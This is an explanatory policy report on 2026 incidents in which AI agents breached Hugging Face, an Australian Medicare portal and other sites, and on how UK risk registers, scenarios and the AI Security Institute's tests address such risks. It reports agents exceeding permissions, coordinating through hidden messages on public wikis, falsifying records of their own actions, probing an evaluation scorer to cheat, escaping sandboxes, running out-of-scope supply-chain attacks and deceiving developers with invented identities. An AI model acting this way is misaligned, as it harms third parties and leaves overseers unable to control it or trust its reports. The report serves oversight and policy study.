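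The attack also reached beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that agents had used four accounts at four other services, two of them only to read data. An agent took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

The greatest danger of wider harm was that altered files could have spread from Hugging Face to the many organisations that download models and datasets from it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it found nothing wrong when it checked published software packages.

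### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal did less damage, but the intrusion took far longer to come to light. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. The portal holds no individual patients' data.

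Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline more than 88 days after the breach. The delay breaks down as follows:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 days |
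| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time anyone at the agency dealt with it | about 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | about 4 days |

OpenAI was thus responsible for about 94% of the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, the US date. Counting from then to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

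The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. It rated the incident as low-impact. On the afternoon of 19 September, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the country's AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying and fixing the problem. The institute and the prime minister's office learnt of the incident only that day, nine days after the email.

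His answer was reasonable for an ordinary website flaw. The agency's cybersecurity staff needed to know whether the weakness was real and whether anyone had used it to take data, but they had no particular reason to ask whether the same kind of agent had visited other government sites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* later reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites.

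OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Checking first has some value, since a vague or mistaken warning also takes up the recipient's time. But the agency could have taken the portal offline without knowing why the agent had entered it, and while OpenAI waited, anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have given notice earlier with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

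Faster notice seems possible. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited this to real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. This is a single case, described by the company itself, but 48 hours is much shorter than 83 days.

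### Cases that outsiders found

Some incidents became public because people outside OpenAI went looking for traces. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that agents had used DseWiki, a German wiki, as another message board. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who traced the activity took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the episode and did not disclose it.

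Two days later, Fortune (2026) described researchers' findings about 12 more websites. Agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times, leaving one user's access key in a public log.

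These sites suffered little harm, and they were easy to investigate because the agents had left public traces. Searching for such traces would miss agents inside a private network, and it depends on a moderator or researcher having time to look into strange messages accumulating on a small website.

OpenAI's own review then found many more cases. On 17 September, the company published its first reports under a new disclosure policy, covering six more incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). A week later, it disclosed unexpected activity by its models on several US government sites (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

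OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 specialised processors. Six months at that rate would cost over $90 million, which few of the affected organisations could afford for a review of their own. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that, as of 1 October, the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

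OpenAI found much of the activity months after it happened, because it had started to search. The growing count therefore does not show that agents misbehaved more often in September than in May. The number of organisations is also a poor measure of severity, since a notice could concern anything from stolen credentials to a few odd requests.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 incidents and says they showed a "loss of control". According to Inc. Russia, some of the incidents in the complaint involved the personal data of organisations' employees, and most had not previously been public. No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta's count of 80 incidents is not directly comparable with OpenAI's count of 100 organisations, because one incident can affect several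 organisations.

### Other developers and a British test

OpenAI's cases dominate the public record, partly because it has disclosed so many. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The first breach happened in April, at least three months before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. Axios reported that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems in testing before release.

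Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. This is useful evidence, but its value depends on how well the search works. After OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal, the company held records of the event that nobody had yet examined closely enough to notice it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Business Standard, 2026). OpenAI described the institute's incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

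The British figure of one in twelve is unusual because it is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Company disclosures generally list only failures, so they cannot show how common failures are. The British figure still does not indicate how customers' agents behave, because they work on other tasks with different permissions and safeguards.

### How much the investigations can establish

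Wijk and colleagues had remarkable access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The investigation did not cover the earlier behaviour in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so it was up to OpenAI to explain why its staff had let the run continue on 27 June.

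OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A public investigator with the power to demand records would not face the same pressure.

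Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained small falsifications. An organisation that relies on an agent's own log may therefore need a second record that the agent cannot change. The investigators also had too much text to analyse themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

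Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Earlier explanations were incomplete. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat on its evaluation, and OpenAI first said that the models were looking for test solutions.

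METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

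### Evidence from tests and ordinary use

The strongest reason for caution about these cases is that many of the agents ran under artificial conditions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had removed safeguards to test what the models could do, and it had unintentionally set some impossible tasks. The company later found that agents in the same evaluation were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. It also found that its automatic reviewer for deployed agents would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

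These results suggest that the rate of such behaviour per agent is much lower in customer use. However, they come from OpenAI itself, which tested the reviewer on an attack it already knew about. Customers also run far more agents, and none of the 2026 disclosures shows whether this outweighs the lower rate.

Test conditions did not protect Hugging Face or Services Australia, because the agents entered real systems. A developer's laboratory should also be one of the easier places to catch an agent, since the developer owns the computers, keeps the logs and can stop the run. If staff there can miss or misread the signs for weeks, a small company that rents an agent will probably do no better unless its agents are much more limited.

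The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the practical lessons are old ones, such as isolating code, limiting access and monitoring the credentials that machines use, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. This is a fair account of how to defend a server, but it leaves out the coordination among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By working together, they achieved things that none could have managed alone.

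The incidents give evidence for two of the ways in which individual agents' behaviour could add up to widespread harm. Agents coordinated without human direction, and they reached one system after another. The incidents show no sign of an uncontrolled chain of infections or of agents failing at many organisations at the same time, and payments, power and health care continued as usual.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

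News reports commonly call these agents "rogue". A serious objection to the word is that it makes the company sound like a victim of its own product, like an employer betrayed by an employee. In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI decided to run the models with fewer safeguards, to connect supposedly separate agents to a shared service and to let the evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, so the company had partly taught them this behaviour.

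Defenders of the word can point out that it describes what the agents did and leaves open who should answer for it. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though nobody told the dog to bite. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some continued after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised. Calling this a software bug or a security lapse would hide that the agents found their own way around the controls.

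The defence works as long as people separate the two questions, but public statements often conflate them. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that agents "can be used in an accidental way". That is true of the intention, but it does not address the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. In reply to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said that all major developers face such risks and that the state had singled out one company. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the first claim, but each company remains just as responsible for its own tests.

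"Ungoverned" is a more useful word for investigators because it leads them to ask which responsible party failed to authorise, watch or stop the agent. The failure differed in the two main cases. In the Medicare portal case, apparently nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to notice the breach when it happened. In the Hugging Face case, people were watching. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, they had traced the activity to the agents and could have stopped the run.

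## Horizon scanning, scenarios and national risk registers

Some governments were thinking about the risks of autonomous AI well before the incidents of 2026. They mainly use horizon scanning, which looks for early signs of change; scenarios, which describe several possible futures; and risk registers, which rank possible emergencies. These methods are meant to ensure that somebody has prepared for an agent misbehaving, but they cannot catch one that is misbehaving today. The UK has published an example of each, so readers can check what they identified.

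### Horizon scanning and the regulators' paper on agents

Horizon scanning starts with weak signals, which are small or ambiguous signs that something may be changing. In June 2026, for example, a government scanner who heard about the agents' pages on DseWiki could have gone through these steps:

1. Record the case with its date and source, alongside research papers, company announcements and reports from other websites.
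2. Group it with similar cases. One wiki with odd pages looks like spam, but several wikis with the same kind of pages suggest that agents are communicating.
3. Judge how much harm the development could do, how soon, and which public body could act on it.
4. Send a short account to that body, including how uncertain the evidence is.

Most weak signals turn out to be unimportant, and officials soon stop reading reports from a scanner who passes them all on. The third step therefore matters most, and it depends heavily on whose problems the scanner has in mind.

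The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also protects consumers; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages.

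The DRCF's horizon-scanning team gathered evidence through desk research and a public call for views. It also had to judge how reliable each signal was. In the original study of GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. Several leading agents had since scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The DRCF treated the higher scores as an imperfect sign of progress, because developers can raise a system's score by tuning it for the test.

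The team then sorted possible futures by how capable agents become and how widely people use them, building on earlier work by the ICO:

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Scarce simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere |
| **High capability** | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents |

In a workshop, experts from the four regulators discussed what new harms each scenario might bring and where the regulators' powers would overlap or conflict. The scenario "Just good enough to be everywhere" deserves attention because even mediocre agents can do great damage if enough of them fail together.

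The paper describes five levels of autonomy. A tool does only what someone asks in the moment. An assistant plans a few steps but leaves the final action to a person, while an operator completes a limited task, such as an expense claim, once someone has authorised it. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, and an autonomous actor manages its own resources with little human help. The DRCF placed most practical uses at the assistant and operator levels and called the two highest levels largely theoretical.

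Its list of risks is nevertheless broad, including errors that cascade from one agent to others, agents that bypass technical limits, and agents that collude on prices without being told to. However, the regulators left out wider risks to society because these fall outside their legal duties. That is a legitimate reason, but it means a paper specifically about agents does not cover what would happen if payments, hospitals and power failed at once.

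### Scenarios for AI in 2030

Scenario writers begin with a question and a date. They list the factors that could affect the answer and pick those that are both important and very uncertain. They then combine different outcomes for these factors into a few contrasting futures, write a story for each, and ask how a policy would perform in all of them.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) follows this method. GO-Science, the UK's Government Office for Science, chose five uncertainties:

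- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it, who can access it and what constraints apply
- how safe it is
- how much people use it, and which people
- the geopolitical context

Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 32 combinations. Nobody could work with that many stories, so GO-Science wrote five:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable but unpredictable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents |
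| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology companies control capable but narrow systems, and automation leads to a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many different actors run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use multiply |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems spread quickly, and one may be impossible to evaluate for all its uses |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere |

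These scenarios are not forecasts, and GO-Science deliberately left out new government policies so that officials could test their own. Suppose a minister wants to require developers to report dangerous agent behaviour. The rule could work fairly well where a few companies control the systems, but it would work badly in the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, where anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's knowledge. The minister would learn that the rule might also need to cover deployers.

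The five uncertainties do not include autonomy. The executive summary instead traces harm to rapid changes in capability, malicious use, ineffective safety systems and the wider effects of well-intentioned use. An agent that acted outside its permissions would count mainly as a failure of safety systems. GO-Science also expected evaluators to find it harder to test AI across all possible uses as it became more general. This matters for agents because every new tool or permission adds situations to test.

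The scenarios had to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for them and a related paper, but acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence and perspectives because it worked quickly.

### How a risk register scores an emergency

A risk register covers emergencies that a government may have to respond to. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. It came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

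The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, because these can change quickly.

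| Score | Likelihood within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials also score impact from 1 to 5. They consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy, and base the score on the most severe effects. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results. The scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill, which gives it an impact score of 5. Its likelihood score is 4. The 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

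### Where autonomous AI sits in the UK's registers

Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in 2023, and that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. The Cabinet Office classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that causes gradual damage, and did not score it the way it scored floods or terrorist attacks. It promised a separate process for chronic risks.

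That process led to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, which identifies 26 chronic risks. The government gathered evidence, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect each other. It did not score likelihood because it considered probabilistic methods less effective for long-lasting, interconnected problems.

The analysis's entry on AI covers biased decisions, data poisoning, disinformation, help for criminals, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It does not mention agents or loss of control. The entry describes people using AI to do harm or AI doing its assigned job badly, and the attack on Hugging Face does not fit either description.

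In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that such scenarios were in the AI Risk Register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He did not say how likely or severe the department thought they were, or who would lead the response.

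Dividing the subject like this has a drawback. Growing dependence on agents is a chronic risk, but agents also pose sudden risks, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which took place over a weekend. A hospital or power company that uses the National Risk Register to plan for emergencies needs to know about the sudden risks too.

To connect the two kinds of risk, the government now requires officials responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. The guide's example is a cyberattack, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. This approach works well when AI strengthens a danger already on the list, but less well when the agent itself is the source of the danger, because there may be no official who feels responsible for it.

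The closest match among the register's new entries is probably "digital resilience failure". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario as a mass outage like the one in July 2024 involving the security company CrowdStrike, on which the UK government based the entry. A faulty update to thousands of agents could cause similar disruption, so preparing for one should help with the other. But a crashed computer usually stops working, while a faulty agent may keep sending payments or changing files as engineers look for the cause. Plans for an outage may therefore cover how to restore a service but not how to find and revoke an agent's credentials.

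### Why likelihood scores are weak for events without precedent

Likelihood scores are most reliable for events with a long record. Suppose that a disaster has not happened for n years, and that it has the same chance p of happening in any year, independently of other years. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If planners rule out any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely, the highest value left is:

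p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n for a long record

| Quiet years on record | Highest yearly chance that still fits | The same chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | more than 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

When no events have been recorded, the lowest likelihood consistent with the record is always zero. After two years without an event, the range of possible likelihoods still covers all five of the register's bands. Planners would need about 7,500 such years to place the risk in the lowest band from the count alone.

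For this reason, planners also use models and related events. They can estimate the chance of a rare flood from rainfall and the shape of a river valley, and they can learn about future pandemics from past outbreaks. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how ungoverned agents cause harm across a society. The assumption that p stays the same is also wrong for agents, because their number, abilities and permissions change from year to year, so a lack of incidents in 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

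Even if experts agreed on a 2% yearly chance of a serious agent incident, its likelihood score would depend on whether officials classed it as malicious. The register assesses malicious risks over two years, which gives a chance of about 4% and a score of 3. It assesses other risks over five years, which gives a chance of almost 10% and a score of 4. Investigators may not know whether an incident was malicious even after it has happened.

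The impact score is also uncertain. Officials have to exclude highly unlikely extremes from the worst case, so they must already know which extremes are highly unlikely. For AI agents, one expert might choose a day without card payments as the worst case, and another might choose a failure that people never fully reverse.

Expert surveys can partly fill the gap. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 international experts. Such a study can show where experts disagree and which risks they would tackle first. It cannot replace a record of events, because the experts have read many of the same papers and seen the same few incidents, and so may share mistaken assumptions that surveying more of them would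 not correct.

A rough score may still be better than none, because a risk without a score can easily drop out of budgets and exercises. A government could publish a range instead of a single band and state what evidence would narrow it. It can also prepare without knowing the likelihood by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, as the UK government already does. This is a sensible way to prepare for agent failures that nobody can predict in detail, but measures such as backup generators for hospitals only limit the damage and do not stop the agent.

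### How other bodies classify the risk

The US Strategic National Risk Assessment counts only large events, and Stix and colleagues used its threshold of economic damage as their upper limit for deviations. The threshold keeps emergency planners focused on what only a national government can handle. But it excludes the small failures that tend to come first, and no reported loss from the 2026 incidents comes close to it, so another body has to track these smaller events.

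Many American proposals, like the British register, start from known dangers. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a framework for US policymakers from the non-profits FAS and FLI, says AI could worsen cyberattacks, information manipulation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This approach makes it easier to find a responsible department, because each of these dangers already has one.

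*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives loss of control more prominence, with a separate heading for assessing this risk alongside the evaluation of AI systems and the prediction of their wider effects. However, it is a research agenda. It shows that scientists want better ways to assess the risk, but it does not make any government responsible for preparing for it.

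*When digital systems fail*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), starts from the damage a failure could do. It warns of a "digital pandemic", a large failure of critical digital systems that escalates faster than current arrangements can handle. It recommends that governments treat unintentional digital disruption as a core risk and map how sectors depend on each other. The UK's new entry on digital resilience failure is a step in this direction.

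UNDRR's approach is probably more useful to emergency planners in the first hours, when they can see that payments have stopped but do not know why. Singapore's becomes more important once they have to stop the cause. A country that adopted only one would be poorly prepared, because it would either be unable to recognise an agent failure or have no plan for the damage.

### What earlier exercises foresaw

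An early UK government forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It covered only the period to 2025, so the incidents of 2026 cannot prove it wrong. In some ways it describes them well, since the agents used stolen credentials and software flaws, as human hackers do. But it does not account for hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody had ordered.

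The AI 2030 scenarios came closer to predicting the kind of harm, but not its source. GO-Science described serious accidents with highly capable, unpredictable AI in a world where such models were open source. In 2026, the best-documented accidents involved models that large companies controlled and were still testing or training. GO-Science had expected reality to mix elements of several scenarios, so the mismatch is not exactly an error, but it shows the danger of testing a policy only against the five scenarios as written. An official who did that might have concentrated on risks after a model's release and overlooked those inside the developer's laboratory.

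GO-Science also used the scenarios to recommend three areas for action that would help in almost any future: reducing bias, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. All three are reasonable, but none would have enabled a government to detect or stop misbehaving agents.

The regulators' paper of March 2026 was the most perceptive about agents. In it, the DRCF warned that agents might develop hidden ways to communicate in pursuit of shared goals, and that a network of agents could cause harm even if each one looked harmless. OpenAI's agents began to show roughly this behaviour in May, though the DRCF had presented hidden communication as speculative and was thinking mainly of markets, such as shops and trading systems, where agents might coordinate prices.

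It is harder to tell what governments did with these warnings. The clearest link is between the 2023 register, which promised a new way of assessing chronic risks, and the analysis that followed two years later. That decision concerned how to assess risks and did not restrict or monitor any AI system. The scenarios contributed to the 2023 summit, but their effect on ministers' decisions there is hard to separate from that of other advice.

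Actual disruption seems to have had a more direct effect. The government added digital resilience failure to the register after the July 2024 outage and revised its scenario for a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* had criticised the 2023 edition for using the word "cascading" only twice in connection with linked failures. The guide to the 2026 edition describes how a power cut could quickly bring down water, communications and transport. Registers evidently improve after a disaster, but that may be too late for a fast-moving agent failure.

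The UK government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for responding to emergencies. It could use the review to decide which department leads when an AI agent causes a crisis in several sectors.

### Whether existing law is enough

Foresight work is often criticised for describing new dangers and then recommending more research, and the regulators' paper is open to this criticism. It warns of cascading errors and hidden communication between agents, but none of the projects the forum planned for 2026/27 deals directly with either. Those projects cover future digital interfaces, consumer robots, everyday experience of new technology and public attitudes to AI. The forum also promised to continue its conversations with industry, government and civil society.

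The regulators say that agents already fall under existing law. They imagine a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges refunds and offers store credit. The ICO could look into its use of personal data, the FCA into the credit, and the CMA into unfair treatment of customers. Ofcom might get involved if the assistant searched other websites. The retailer could not escape its legal duties by arguing that the assistant had acted on its own.

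This argument is strong when one company has deployed the agent and its customers know whom to complain to. The CMA can decide by itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it. A special law on agents might only repeat duties the retailer already has, and legislators could easily write it around products that disappear within a year.

The argument is weaker when several companies' agents cause harm together. The DRCF acknowledges that opaque interactions and cascading errors could make it harder to establish who is responsible. A law that applies can still be of little use if nobody can show which company broke it. Most of the remedies the regulators describe also come after the harm, which may be acceptable for a wrongly refused refund but not for a failure that spreads within minutes.

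The attack on Hugging Face is an even harder case for the four regulators. The agents were working on a developer's internal evaluation, so they had no customers, sold no financial products and ran no search service. Data protection law might apply if they had reached personal data. Otherwise, the regulators' duties, as the paper describes them, barely cover a laboratory whose agents escape their limits.

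The regulators were also taking practical steps. The CMA had already published guidance for businesses that use agents, the ICO was preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and the FCA was working with companies to test AI systems as they deployed them. The forum also stated clearly that its paper was for discussion and did not set policy.

The criticism is fairer of the forum's joint plan. The regulators committed to monitoring developments and adapting, but they did not specify which developments would lead to which actions. They could have agreed, for example, to begin a joint review as soon as agents were found coordinating on public websites without being instructed to. The press reports of September 2026 would then have triggered one.

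## Government testing of models before release

A testing institute can give a model a task and watch what happens, whereas foresight teams have to imagine what AI agents might do. If the developer shares an early version, the institute can test it before public release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI has over a hundred technical experts.

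### How an institute tests a model

A test starts with a threat, such as an agent that takes over a company's network. AISI works out what the attacker would have to do and builds tasks that require it. It began by adapting public hacking puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and poorly represented defenders watching for intruders. AISI still uses narrow tasks to test single skills, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of them, in four levels of difficulty. To test whole attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges.

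Testers then run the model several times on each task, because it may approach the task differently each time. They compare the results with those of earlier models or of people. In AISI's question tests, for example, human experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and AISI found that the leading models had since far surpassed the experts in biology. The institute tells the developer about any weaknesses, ideally in time to fix them before release, and publishes some of its results.

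A single success proves that a model can do something, but measuring how often it succeeds takes many more runs. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports these figures, notes that the range was easier than a real network because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that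 would have set off an alarm.

AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and its computers have automated protection. AISI did not plant a route to the target, an administrator's scrambled password, and gave the models no hints. Two models released in 2026 succeeded, although AISI had predicted that none would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

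| Range | Model | Successful runs | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

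The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance, unlike the jump on Zero Energy. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' standard protections for passwords was off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a faulty setting also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. The fault makes the result weaker evidence about attacks from outside. It probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

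Other organisations learnt what GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do only after customers had them, which makes the tests less useful as an early warning. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the public learnt the result on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September. The public versions do, however, include safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

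### Tests of self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new computers would be much harder to contain, because switching off one copy would leave the others running. It would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), find enough computing power, install itself there and keep running. Testers can set tasks for each step separately and see progress long before any model can complete them all.

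AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for such abilities, in spring 2025. In March 2026, it added SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, described early signs of abilities linked to autonomy. AISI had seen these signs only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

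That reassurance lasted no more than seven months before OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face's servers. Running an independent copy of a large model is still much harder than breaking into a server, because it needs expensive hardware, and somebody would probably notice if that hardware were taken over.

### What a model tends to do

In all of these tests, the model does what the testers ask. A model that can break into a network may never do so without being asked, so institutes also test what a model tends to do. They give the model a legitimate task with clear limits and see whether it crosses them.

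AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. It had the model carry out a security test in a simulation where some systems were off limits, and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

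GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, so unclear instructions may not fully explain the behaviour. The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm refusal might have prevented some of the attacks. But many companies use agents so that nobody has to answer such questions, and in that setting it is dangerous for an agent to treat a vague reply as consent.

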